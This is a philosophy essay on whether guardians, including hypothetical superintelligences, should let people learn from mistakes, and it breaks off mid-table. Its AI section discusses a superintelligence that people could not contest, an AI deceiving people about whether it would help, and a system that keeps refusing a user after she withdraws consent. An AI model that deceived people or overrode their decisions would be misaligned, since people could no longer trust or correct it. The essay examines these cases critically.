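Only the objection about gentler ways of teaching depends on omnipotence, and even that one partly applies to weaker guardians. Ana's mother can't make Ana wise by wishing it, but she can show her the accounts of a failed café, so she has to explain why Ana should lose real money instead. The more ways a guardian has to teach people safely, the harder it is to justify letting them get hurt.

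The objection about crushing harm applies to every guardian, and it is stronger against those who aren't God. Hick can say that the dead go on learning. A parent or a government can't promise that, so they can't defend a fatal mistake, or any other irreversible harm, as a lesson for the person who suffers it. They may also lack an excuse that Swinburne gives God, since he believes that not even God can know in advance what people will freely choose, whereas Ana's mother has foreseen that the café will fail.

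It is also harder for an ordinary guardian to justify letting someone learn from a mistake that harms other people. Suppose that Ana hires two waiters, who lose their jobs when the café closes. Her mother didn't give the waiters life or bring them up, so by Swinburne's account she has no parental right to let them suffer for Ana's education. Her mother may still be right to sign, perhaps because the waiters knew that new cafés often close and took the jobs anyway. But then the risk to the waiters is justified by their consent rather than by Ana's lesson.

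Rowe's complaint applies to any guardian who can speak. Ana's mother can tell her beforehand that the café will fail, or come round on the evening it closes, without being omnipotent. But she has one of Hick's reasons to keep some distance, because if she sat in the café every day, Ana might start running it to please her. So she could stay away while Ana is learning to run it, as long as Ana knows she can call.

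## Guardians far more intelligent than people

Some writers on artificial intelligence have asked what kind of guardian people should build, whereas theologians have to explain the conduct of one they believe already exists. These writers have in mind a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. If such a machine could prevent Ana's mistakes, should its designers want it to?

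### Fred's two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with a much simpler choice. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, or secretly move the diamond into A. They could also let Fred take the empty box, so that he chooses more carefully next time.

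The last option is a simple version of the argument from learning, and Yudkowsky lists it without giving it special weight. He insists only that a helper can't consider it unproblematic to give Fred box A just because he asked for it. Fred wanted the box with the diamond, and he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision. Similarly, Ana's decision is to invest in the café, but she wants a business that survives and pays her back.

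If box B rattles and Fred didn't bother to shake it, opening an empty box would show him a mistake he can learn from. But if the boxes look identical, he has only guessed wrong, and more care won't help him.

It is easy to say what Fred would want if he knew one more fact. It is much harder if he would first need years of education, or if his wiser self would want something he can't understand today. Yudkowsky calls this the distance between a person and his volition. He thinks a friend should act on a guess about what Fred would want only if Fred would readily agree with it, because people are bad at judging what others would want and evolution has made them too eager to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good. So if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision.

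Yudkowsky doesn't think the value of learning from one's own mistakes settles whether a superintelligence should overrule people. He imagines a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants the wish once Fred angrily orders the genie to stop talking back. Yudkowsky thinks giving Fred such a genie would be little better than shooting him.

Yudkowsky's two reasons a friend should hold back from interfering are that the friend may judge badly and may have an urge to meddle. Neither reason would apply to a guardian that judged reliably and had no such urge. But Fred's wish to the genie is deadly, and nearly everyone who defends letting people make mistakes makes an exception for deadly ones. So the case doesn't show that a superintelligence should overrule Fred about a diamond or Ana about a café.

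### Rules instead of management

Yudkowsky's machine would act for humanity as a whole. It would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes that people shared.

He guessed that people would want the machine to set a few background rules, something like laws of nature, rather than manage the details of individual lives. One of the present rules is that people grow old, weaken and die, and he would happily replace it. People should be able to understand the rules, predict their effects and learn all of them in a reasonable time. He left this idea out of the machine's initial design because it was only a guess and people might prefer something else.

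Suppose one of the new rules were that nobody ever goes hungry or homeless. Ana could still invest in the café and lose her savings, but she would keep her flat. Like the rug that Kant wanted parents to put down for toddlers, the rule makes mistakes less dangerous without anyone having to decide whether Ana may invest. She might take a little less care over the lease because of the rule, but with $40,000 to lose, she would still have plenty of reason to read it.

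Yudkowsky expected the machine to give "emergency first aid" and leave humanity to do its own work. He even thought it would hurt people if the machine argued with them or showed them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. Otherwise they might one day be unable to answer a question without asking the machine. Like Humboldt's worry about advice from the state, this seems too strict, since Ana should get an answer if she asks whether the café will fail.

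### Help that makes effort pointless

The blog post *Free to Optimize* (2009) defends background rules by comparing them with the law. Courts often follow precedent even when a later judge could reach a better decision, because people can plan their lives only if they can predict how judges will rule. Gravity is even more predictable. Everyone knows it has no exceptions, so nobody prays to it to spare an aeroplane, and engineers learn how it works and design aeroplanes accordingly. If a powerful being made exceptions, people would spend their time asking for them.

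The post describes two ways help can harm the person who gets it. Very strong help can break the link between people's choices and what happens to them, though human helpers seldom break it completely, because they can't control that much of anyone's life. People who are sure of being helped may also stop using their own strength, like some heirs with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund.

To see how a superintelligence might break it, suppose that one forecasts that Ana will earn $999,750 if left alone. It wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and leaves. She then earns $999,750, as expected. It looks as though she made 99.975 percent of the money herself. But if the AI had forecast that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. Compare it with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 regardless:

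| What Ana earns | Gift that tops her up | Total with the top-up | Total with a flat gift of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, yet it may interfere less with Ana's life, because every dollar she earns still makes her a dollar richer. With the top-up, she ends up with a million whatever she does. She could still see from her accounts that a bad lease had cost her $100,000 in earnings, but she would have little reason to care.

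One objection is that the AI leaves after giving Ana the $250, so the rest of her money depends on her, since she would have only $250 if she stopped working then. The reply in the post draws on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices very reliably. The being offers you a closed box and a small sum of money, and it has put a fortune in the box only if it predicted that you would leave the small sum behind. Some philosophers say you should take both, since your choice can't change what is already in the box. Others say you should take only the box, since people who do that find it full. If the second group is right, Ana can similarly reason that if she were going to stop working, the AI would have foreseen it and given her more. So people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may also disagree about how much of her million Ana earned.

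The AI's reasons matter too. Suppose it gave Ana a flat million because it had forecast her earnings and wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750. Ana would receive the same cheque, but the AI would again have fixed the result in advance. A commenter on the post puts this more simply by asking what the AI would have done if Ana had worked more or less. This seems right, and it avoids having to say which of the AI's thoughts count as interference.

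A flat gift keeps the link between choice and result, but it doesn't solve the problem of the heirs, because Ana may work less once she has a million dollars in the bank. An AI could try to prevent this by pretending it would never help, and then helping in an emergency. *Free to Optimize* says this didn't work well for the central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. A superintelligence might be a better liar, but the post rejects the lie because people want to control their own lives, not just believe that they do.

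The post's solution is a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes. Another commenter doubts that the rules could be that simple, because the things people care about are complicated. A rule such as "Nobody may be ruined by a lease", for example, requires someone to decide what counts as ruin. If a machine decides that case by case, people will start appealing to it, and it will be managing individual lives after all.

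### Superintelligence as a parent

*What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a superintelligence should be like a parent to humanity. It suggests that an oracle or a genie would be too passive, and too willing to carry out malicious or badly informed requests. A good parent protects children but also wants them to become independent, and so lets them explore where small mistakes can't become catastrophes and slowly removes support as they grow more competent. The post advises future superintelligences to give people room to fail, as long as they don't hurt themselves or get discouraged, and to let them pursue what they really want even if it seems silly for a while.

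The author calls this "riffing", and it seems sound as advice to a parent. It also reverses a common picture of AI as humanity's child and eventual replacement.

But a child who makes a mistake is usually the one who learns from it, and this is less true of humanity. If one generation builds its cities on a flood plain, some of them may drown, and it may be their grandchildren who learn not to build there. So a superintelligence that gave *humanity* room to fail would often be letting some people suffer so that others could learn, which even Swinburne allowed only to someone with a parent's rights over the sufferer. The proposal works better if the superintelligence treats each person as the child, and the mistakes are ones like Ana's.

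### Foresight

A father who lets his daughter climb a tree knows that she might fall, but not which branch will break or whether she will be more careful afterwards. A superintelligence might know that Ana will sign the agreement on Tuesday, lose her savings within fourteen months and check every lease for the rest of her life. It might also be able to prevent all this with a hint too slight for her to notice. Then each of her mistakes would happen only because the guardian had examined it and allowed it.

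Permitting mistakes in this way comes close to arranging them. Suppose Ana is about to make 30 mistakes this year, and her guardian lets her make the 12 that will teach her most and quietly prevents the rest. The guardian didn't cause any of the 12, and the café, for example, was her own idea. But it has still chosen what she will learn from her mistakes.

The test from *Free to Optimize* distinguishes two reasons the guardian might have for doing nothing on Tuesday. If its rule is to leave alone every choice that won't ruin Ana, then what happens to her depends on what she chooses, so the guardian has left the decision to her. If it permits the café because of what the café will teach her, and would have prevented a less instructive failure, then it hasn't left the decision to her, because what happens depends largely on its plans for her.

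Exact foresight also makes it difficult to give advice without deciding the result. Ana's mother can say what she thinks of the café and see what Ana does. A superintelligence might know that one true sentence would persuade Ana to keep her money and that another true sentence would not. Whichever it chooses, it knows what she will do next, and the same is true if it stays silent. Its best option may be to explain every risk in the same plain way, without working out how she will respond.

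A guardian that knew the future also couldn't justify allowing a mistake on the chance that the person would learn from it. In the numerical model, Leo's father has to guess how likely Leo is to learn from a broken gearbox. A superintelligence that knew Leo would learn nothing couldn't defend the breakdown as a lesson. It could still say that the van was Leo's to buy, but that argument appeals to his sovereignty rather than to what he would learn.

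Perhaps no guardian could see so far ahead. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody could predict an individual perfectly, partly because of quantum randomness, and that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person. He expects predictions about humanity as a whole to be far more reliable than predictions about one person, such as Ana. A guardian with these limits would be more like a real parent. But a guardian wouldn't need perfect foresight to see that a café with too high a rent will probably close, since Ana's mother can already see that.

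### Permanence

Ana's mother won't always be there to read her leases, but a superintelligence might be. If it were, Ana would never face a decision alone, so in the numerical model no lesson would be worth any harm.

A defender of the argument from learning can answer that even a very reliable guardian might break down, and that people could by then be badly prepared to manage without it. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines a well-meaning artificial general intelligence that makes better decisions than people do about what to eat, whom to marry and which job to take. People would gradually hand over these decisions and lose the ability to make them. Krook cites a survey of 319 office workers by Microsoft researchers, in which workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. This is weak evidence of lost ability, because the workers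 were describing their own effort, and people may reasonably think less hard about a task that the software does well.

If the breakdown is possible, some practice is worth having as insurance. That doesn't mean people should practise by losing their savings. A superintelligence could presumably build something like Noor's simulation and let people experience bankruptcy there first.

Whether the guardian stays is also partly up to the guardian and its designers. Yudkowsky wanted his machine to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and said it should not last forever. In the LessWrong proposal, the machine slowly withdraws its support. A guardian has to let people practise if it intends to leave, but can say that practice is pointless if it intends to stay. So it can't justify blocking Ana's mistakes by treating its own permanence as fixed, just as Leo's father can't take his future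 refusals for granted.

If the guardian has good reasons to stay and is reliable, the defender has to say that being able to run one's own life is valuable in itself. Krook goes further and assumes that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. He thinks people should choose worse lives under their own direction over better lives under the machine's, because mistakes are "simply the cost of being human".

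Krook's own example of self-driving cars suggests that this is too strong. According to the insurance data he cites, cars driven by Waymo's system led to 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury than cars driven by people. Someone who lets the car drive loses a little autonomy, but he and the people around him are much less likely to get hurt. Most of us would accept that. Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party because it is raining. Far fewer people would accept that car, because it would take away a decision about friendship as well as one about driving.

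Krook compares life under such a machine to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control of a person's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, worked and toured for most of that time, and told the judge that she wanted her life back. Her case shows how much an adult can resent such control. It is less useful for judging a guardian that is assumed to be wiser than the person it controls, because nobody could assume that her guardians were wiser than she was.

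### A child who never catches up

Parents who tell a six-year-old that she will understand when she is older are usually right. In Namuh, too, the D's eventually become T's. But a superintelligence might stay as far ahead of Ana as it was when she was born, or pull further ahead. If it let people make their own decisions only once they were its equals, it would never let them do so.

Under a lower standard, such as the minimum competence most adults already have, the guardian would have hardly any adults to parent.

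In the LessWrong post, humanity's agency instead increases as civilization matures, but the post doesn't say who would decide that civilization had matured enough. If the guardian decides, it is in the same position as Mill's colonial governor. It may not share the governor's interest in keeping his job, but its subjects have only its own assurance of that.

Yudkowsky thought people should take over from the machine and decide things by direct vote once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. People could meet this standard, since it doesn't require them to equal the machine in intelligence. But in his proposal, the machine would measure how well their decisions match their volitions.

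### Kind masters

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a superintelligence would make people its pets even if it were perfectly kind. Giving people room to fail wouldn't change this, because they would still have an owner.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. According to Pettit, one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, that is, without having to consider the other's interests as the other sees them. He dominates even if he never interferes. Citizens of a well-run democracy can be free although the state has power over them, because they can contest what it does and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow points out that writers on superintelligence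 usually assume it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, nobody could contest its decisions effectively, and everyone would be free only as long as it wished.

Sparrow argues that even if engineers built a machine that was certain never to want to harm us, it would still dominate us, because it *could* harm us if it wanted to. He would be satisfied only if the machine's design made wanting to harm us impossible. He doubts that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives forever would also be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might turn out to differ from our own.

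Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks we would fail this test with a superintelligence and would try to please it, as dogs try to please the people who feed them. Trying to please it would interfere with learning too. If Ana picks her investments by guessing what her guardian would like, she practices judging her guardian rather than businesses.

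Sparrow's objection doesn't depend on learning, so unlike the argument from learning, it applies even to a guardian that lets Ana make every mistake she wants to. That guardian would still be granting her only what Feinberg called home rule.

But the objection may be too broad. By this standard, a superintelligence that flew to another galaxy and never came back would still dominate us, as long as it could return. It is hard to believe that this would make Ana less free to open a café. How likely a power is to be used, and how much people have to adjust their lives to it, seem to matter as well as the power itself. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he says we should regard the prospect as a threat. If so, the loss of freedom is a very serious harm, but one that other considerations can outweigh. He concludes that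 anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider doing AI research at all.

### A guardian that doubts itself

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks designers could make a superintelligence less inclined to rule. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he recommends that it be humble, cautious and multilateral. He compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than her students and could win any argument with them, but accepts that a student might still be right about a passage. She can stay humble by imagining an equally expert colleague who agrees with the student.

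A cautious machine would try a small step, wait to see how people reacted, and often refrain from doing what it thought best. A multilateral one would seek the approval of people and differently designed AIs before it acted. Schwitzgebel's reason is that an agent who always acts on its own view of what is best decides for the whole world. If any one of 100 people can carry out an action alone and 99 of them think it is a bad idea, the one who disagrees will do it.

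He adds that several superintelligences would limit each other's foresight. To predict what a rival will do, a machine might have to reproduce all of the rival's reasoning, which it can't do in time if the rival is just as fast and is reacting to it. Rivals might also be able to stop one another, which would partly answer Sparrow, but people would then depend on the machines continuing to disagree.

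A real guardian could be wrong, and humility about that is a good reason to hold back. This reason doesn't apply if we assume, as we have with Ana's mother, that the guardian is right about the café. Even then, the guardian could be humble about how much the café matters to Ana, since Ana may know that better than anyone.

Schwitzgebel's other model does apply to a guardian that is always right. He reads the ancient Daoists as valuing the patterns of the world, including life and death, for their own sake. A Daoist superintelligence might regard people the way a nature lover regards wild animals, and let nature take its "sometimes painful course" without interfering for their supposed benefit. It would let Ana invest. But a nature lover who lets a lion chase an antelope isn't doing so for the antelope's sake. This guardian would leave Ana alone even if her mistake were going to kill her,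 because it cares about the process and not specifically about her. The argument from learning, by contrast, is supposed to rest on Ana's own good.

Jared Harris, a commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, worried that such a guardian might slide into preserving human life as natural scenery, whatever people wanted. People who love nature, for example, still cull deer. He also worried that the guardian might manage people invisibly while they believed they had done everything themselves. Schwitzgebel replied that he was inclined to agree.

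### Help that people ask for

Most of these proposals involve one machine that looks after everybody. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) imagine a less dramatic future in which many AI systems help different people flourish in different ways. They contrast their aim with Yudkowsky's because they don't assume that everyone's wishes would converge if people thought for long enough. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

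They want to avoid paternalism by letting users choose what a system should help them become. In what they call consented guidance, a user authorises a system to bring her actions into line with her own deeper goals. They contrast this with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets or enforces those goals. They compare consented guidance to hiring a doctor or lawyer, who knows much more than the client but leaves the final choice to the client.

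Suppose Ana tells such a system in January that she never wants to risk more than a quarter of her savings on one investment. In March, she asks it to send all $40,000 to her friend. Laukkonen and colleagues would like systems to resist, when necessary, short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. If the system reminds her of what she said and waits for an answer, it is helping her. If it still refuses after she has thought it over and changed her mind, her consent in January no longer covers what it is doing, and it is acting as an ordinary paternalist. So she has to be able to withdraw her consent. People can dismiss a doctor or a lawyer, but Sparrow worries that nobody could dismiss a superintelligence.

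Laukkonen and colleagues also ask whether a system helps its users grow or makes them dependent. They suggest counting it as successful if it helps someone finish a task and also teaches them to do it alone later, or at least to supervise it expertly. They note that existing tests of whether AI supports flourishing mostly consist of single questions and answers, and they call for studies that follow users over time. Such a study might check whether Ana, after a year of using the system, can assess a lease without it.

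This would detect the kind of dependence Krook fears. But a system could do very well on it while preventing every serious mistake, by teaching Ana on practice leases and stopping her before she signed a bad one. As with the apprentice whose master catches every error, the researchers would also have to look at choices in which the system did not intervene.

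## Guidance that leaves room for error

A guardian can allow minor mistakes while protecting against serious ones. A father teaching his son to swim starts in the shallow end, walks beside him for a few lessons, and then moves a few steps away. The boy decides when to let go of the side. He will swallow some water, but he is very unlikely to drown.

The father uses two kinds of help. Scaffolding is support that the guardian withdraws as the learner's skill grows, as the father does by moving away. A loss limit is a rule that caps the damage but leaves the choice open, as the shallow end does. Scaffolding has to end at some point, or the learner depends on it, but people can keep a loss limit for life, like a 60-year-old who still takes only $50 to the casino.

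### A plan and a limit for Ana

Before Ana signs, her mother could ask for a written plan that includes the number of customers the café needs. If the rent is $6,000 a month and the café makes $2 on each customer after paying for ingredients and wages, it needs 3,000 customers a month, or 100 a day, to cover the rent. Ana can then spend a day on the street counting the people who walk past. If there are only 90, she may find the mistake herself.

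For Ana's next investment, her mother might check only the rent, and after that Ana would write her plans alone. They should agree on this at the start, because otherwise her mother could always find one more thing to check.

The plan may not change Ana's mind. She might count 90 people and decide that her friend's cakes will bring in customers from other streets. Her mother would then have to sign or refuse, as before. But they could agree on a sum that Ana can afford to lose, say $4,000. On our earlier numbers, her mother should sign for that amount if Ana would learn as much from losing it as from losing the original amount.

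Ana might not learn as much with such a small share. She might have no say over the menu, or the café might never open. Some choices, such as whether to have a child, can't be made on a smaller scale.

The limit isn't paternalism if Ana agrees to it. But if her mother says "$4,000 or nothing", her mother is still blocking most of the investment for Ana's own good. Ana has less to complain about than if her mother refused to sign for anything, but the conflict between them remains.

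### Graduated driving licences

American states have tried both kinds of help on millions of teenagers. Under graduated driver licensing, which began in 1996, a new driver first spends several months driving only with an adult in the car. The state then lets her drive alone but bans her from driving late at night, carrying several young passengers, or both. Later she gets a full licence. In most states, people who wait until they are 18 can skip these stages.

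The adult in the passenger seat provides scaffolding. The restrictions on driving at night and carrying passengers are close to loss limits, though they forbid some trips and only reduce the chance of a fatal crash. These laws are only partly paternalistic, because new drivers also kill other people, but they are still a good test of whether protecting beginners merely postpones their learning.

Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, used figures on fatal crashes in every state for each quarter from 1986 to 2007. They compared quarters in which a state had a graduated programme with quarters in which it had none of the main elements. Stronger programmes restricted both night driving and passengers, and weaker ones restricted only one of these. They adjusted for differences between states, long-term trends and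 other traffic laws, among other things. Masten's doctoral dissertation, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (2011), also gives the results for weaker programmes. In the table, a ratio of 0.74 means 26 percent fewer fatal crashes per person than without a programme:

| Age of driver | Stronger programmes (95 percent confidence interval) | Weaker programmes (95 percent confidence interval) |
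|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.84) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.94) |
| 17 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.01) | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.04) |
| 18 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.23) | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.18) |
| 19 | 1.05 (0.98 to 1.13) | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.08) |
| 16 to 19 combined | 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03) | 0.99 (0.95 to 1.03) |

According to the journal's press release, *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011), the programmes were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. Masten and his colleagues wrote in an early version of the paper, included in his dissertation, that 75 percent of the reduction among younger teenagers was "merely delayed rather than prevented".

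They offered two explanations for the increase. One is that supervised driving is "co-driving", so a teenager can't learn to regulate herself or take full responsibility for a car until she drives alone, which the programmes delay by at least six months. If so, teenagers learned less under protection than they would have by driving alone. The other is that some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the programmes, which puts more complete beginners on the road at that age. In that case, the extra crashes involved people who had never had the protection. The data grouped all 18-year-old drivers together, so the researchers couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

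The increase also depends on the adjustments. Before adjustment, the fatal crash rate among 18-year-olds was 38.6 per 100,000 people a year under strong programmes and 54.4 without a programme. Some adjustment was necessary because crash rates were also changing for other reasons, but a slightly different adjustment might have removed the 12 percent increase.

Later research has mostly failed to confirm it. In *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure*, Foss, Masten and Martell (2014) studied over 1.1 million new drivers in North Carolina and about 517,000 in California during their first three years of driving. Those licensed at 16 under the graduated programmes were less likely to crash than those licensed at 16 before the programmes began. The programmes made almost no difference for people who started at 17 or later. Foss and colleagues also cite a national survey in which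 teenagers rarely gave the programme as a reason for waiting.

Foss, who had worked on the 2011 study, returned to the question in *Graduated Driver Licensing for Older Novice Drivers* (Curry, Foss and Williams, 2017), which noted that the evidence was mixed but that more recent studies had found no harm to 18-year-olds. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reads the later research the same way. *The Effect of Extending Graduated Driver Licensing to Older Novice Drivers* (Wang, Foss and colleagues, 2019) reports some evidence that crash rates stay 3 to 5 percent lower for up to five years after teenagers get a full licence.

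If so, protecting young drivers does more than postpone their crashes, but it doesn't seem to teach the drivers much. Curry and colleagues think that the learner period works mainly by reducing how much beginners drive and how dangerous their trips are, and that most of the benefit comes while the restrictions last.

The opposite worry is about people who skip the protection. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) found that Ohio applicants aged 16 and 17 did better on the licence examination than those aged 18 to 24. The younger applicants had to take driver training and go through the graduated programme, and the older ones didn't have to. In *Causal Factors Associated with Higher Crash Rates Among Young Drivers*, the Governors Highway Safety Association (2025) says that people who wait until 18 or later to get a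 licence crash more than any other new drivers, and plans research into why. Lack of training may be the reason, but many of them waited because they couldn't afford a car, and they may differ from other drivers in other ways.

Extending the restrictions to older beginners didn't help in Indiana. In 2015, the state added limits on night driving and passengers for new drivers aged 18 to 20, who already had to spend six months as learners. Wang and colleagues examined the records of 56,534 drivers. Those who got their licences at 18 under the new rules were about 12 percent more likely to crash in their first year than those who got them at 18 under the old rules. The increase was 16 percent for 19-year-olds, and there was no reliable change for 20-year-olds. The share of crashes that happened at night stayed the same, so the limits may hardly have changed when people drove. The law also exempted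 drivers who would have found the limits inconvenient. A loss limit only works if people can live with it, and a 20-year-old may need to drive to a night shift.

All this fits better with the claim that learners need the freedom to make mistakes than with the claim that they need to suffer from them. New drivers of all ages improve rapidly in their first six months of driving alone, and most of them don't crash in that time. They can learn from braking too late and stopping a metre from the car in front.

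### Hints and answers

A tutor who gives a student every answer removes the chance to make mistakes and most of the practice. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how this affects learning in a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms at one large school in the autumn of 2023. The students had four 90-minute practice sessions covering about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics.

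One group had only textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model, GPT-4. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, teachers contributed material to GPT Tutor, and its designers built it to give hints rather than answers.

The chatbots improved students' scores on the practice problems. But when the students later took an exam without help, those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had a chatbot. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm. Bastani and colleagues think that students without the safeguards used the chatbot as a "crutch" while practising and so did worse on their own.

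The practice scores would have misled anyone who used them to judge what students had learned. Similarly, the master joiner can learn little about his apprentice from the furniture.

It is less clear that the hints made the difference. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both the hints and the teachers' material, and the experiment changed both at once. GPT Tutor's success was also modest, since it largely avoided a harm that a textbook avoids too. The results also don't show that missing out on mistakes harmed the GPT Base students. They may have been harmed by missing out on the work of solving problems, which students can do without getting anything wrong.

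The students used GPT-4, now an old model, but a chatbot that gets more problems right is probably even more tempting to copy from. Newer work includes an April 2026 paper titled after its conclusion, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

Ana's mother faces a similar choice between giving Ana the answer and giving her a hint. She gave the answer when she said the rent was too high, but Ana didn't believe it. A hint would be to ask how many customers Ana would need each day. If Ana works that out, she can do the same sum for the next business.

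### Dignity of risk

Some people rarely get to make ordinary mistakes because others assume they can't cope with them. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the term of its time, Robert Perske objected to treating people with intellectual disabilities this way. He ran an association in Omaha that supported them, and he had travelled to Sweden and Denmark to see what people there did differently.

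He thought that removing all risk from people's lives damaged their sense of dignity, held back their development and lowered them in the eyes of others. At one institution, a ten-year-old boy got lost in the woods in freezing weather. Ray and Elmer, two teenagers who lived there, asked to join the search, and they found the boy after the staff took some time to agree. Another 75 teenagers could have been searching too if the staff had been used to letting them take risks.

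In Stockholm, Perske saw youth clubs founded by Bengt Nirje, where young people with intellectual disabilities and students were members together. To become a full member, a young person with a disability had to learn to get from home to the clubroom in the city centre. The club might then go to an unfamiliar part of the city for the evening and leave its members to find their own way home. A boarding school near Vingåker let its pupils live in a flat for a weekend and then come back to talk about how it went.

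The argument from learning applies well to these cases because the risks were mostly small, the young people had many more journeys ahead of them, and at Vingåker somebody helped them think about what had happened. Someone who takes the right bus home also learns the route, and a later account, the Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas*, says that people grow from their successes as well as their mistakes.

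But learning was only one of Perske's reasons. He wanted people to have their "fair and prudent share" of risk, by which he meant roughly the risks that others ordinarily take, as far as the person could handle them. He described homes with beautiful spiral staircases that anybody could fall down. The staircases were there because other Swedes had them, not to make the residents better at climbing stairs. Perske thought that without them, the residents would conclude that others saw them as less capable. This reason would apply even to someone who had nothing left to learn.

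Ordinary risks can still be too high. Perske admired workshops where people with disabilities operated heavy punch presses under the same conditions as other workers. He reported that they mostly worked safely, as their foremen expected, but he gave no accident figures. If a press regularly crushes people's hands, it needs a guard to protect all workers, with or without disabilities.

Ana can make a similar complaint about fairness. Other 26-year-olds can lose their savings on a café without needing their mothers' signatures, and she needs one only because her account dates from childhood. Her mother replies that other mothers would also refuse if they could. That may be true, but it doesn't make the arrangement fair.

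### Supported decision-making

Some people need more than a chance to practise making decisions. In supported decision-making, someone they trust helps them understand a decision and make it themselves. According to *Perspectives on the essential skills of healthcare decision making*, a supporter of someone with an intellectual disability has to work out which decisions the person needs help with, find ways to make the information accessible, and agree with the person on how they will work together.

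Suppose Tomás, who has Down syndrome, is choosing between two flats. His sister explains both tenancy agreements in plain words and visits the flats with him. He prefers the one above a bar because he likes the music. She tells him that the music goes on until two in the morning, and they go back one night to listen. He takes the flat anyway. His sister thinks he will regret it, but she helps him fill in the form.

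Her help isn't scaffolding, because she may never withdraw it. Tomás might always need someone to explain a tenancy agreement and still run his own life, as people do with the help of lawyers. So supported decision-making doesn't depend on the developmental premise, because helpers should respect his decision whether or not he gets better at deciding. Unlike some arrangements parents make for adults with limited autonomy, it also isn't paternalism, as long as he wants the help and can refuse it.

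The United Nations' Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has encouraged countries to move from guardianship to support of this kind, and Spain changed its laws accordingly in 2021. But *Supported Decision‐Making Inventory* notes that paternalistic assumptions remain common in law, organisations and everyday life. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) notes that many mental health professionals accept in principle that patients should take part in decisions about their treatment, yet patients widely report that staff exclude them.

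Francis and colleagues reviewed research on the outcomes of shared and supported decisions. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) drew on 81 papers about how adults with intellectual disabilities and the people who care for them experience everyday decisions, and what helps or hinders those decisions. People's experiences matter, but good experiences don't show that support leads to better decisions. To test that, researchers would have to compare outcomes for people who had support with outcomes for similar people whose guardians decided for them. They would also have to avoid counting a decision as bad merely because a guardian would have decided differently.

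A serious worry is that services will use the language of choice to excuse neglect. Suppose Tomás moves in, stops opening his post and gets an eviction notice. A support worker could say that he has a right to make mistakes and save an afternoon's work by not visiting. But Tomás may not know what the letters say, in which case he hasn't chosen to ignore the landlord. Respecting his choices requires someone to sit down and read the post with him, which usually takes more time than deciding for him. If he then understands the notice and still won't pay, he is making a decision, though his sister should keep trying to change his mind and find him somewhere else to live.

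His sister's support could also go wrong in the other direction, if she describes the quiet flat so warmly that he takes it to please her. She would then have made the decision, but it would look like his, so probably nobody would question it.

### When people know about the safety net

Someone who knows that a guardian will limit the damage from their mistakes may behave differently and so learn something different. This is one form of the worry that help weakens effort, but whether it applies depends on what the guardian limits.

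Suppose that checking the lease properly would take Ana a weekend, which she values at $300, and would reduce her chance of losing the money by 20 percentage points. If she thinks only about the money, she will check it under some arrangements but not others:

| Arrangement | The most Ana can lose | What the check is worth to her | Is it worth her weekend? |
|---|---|---|---|
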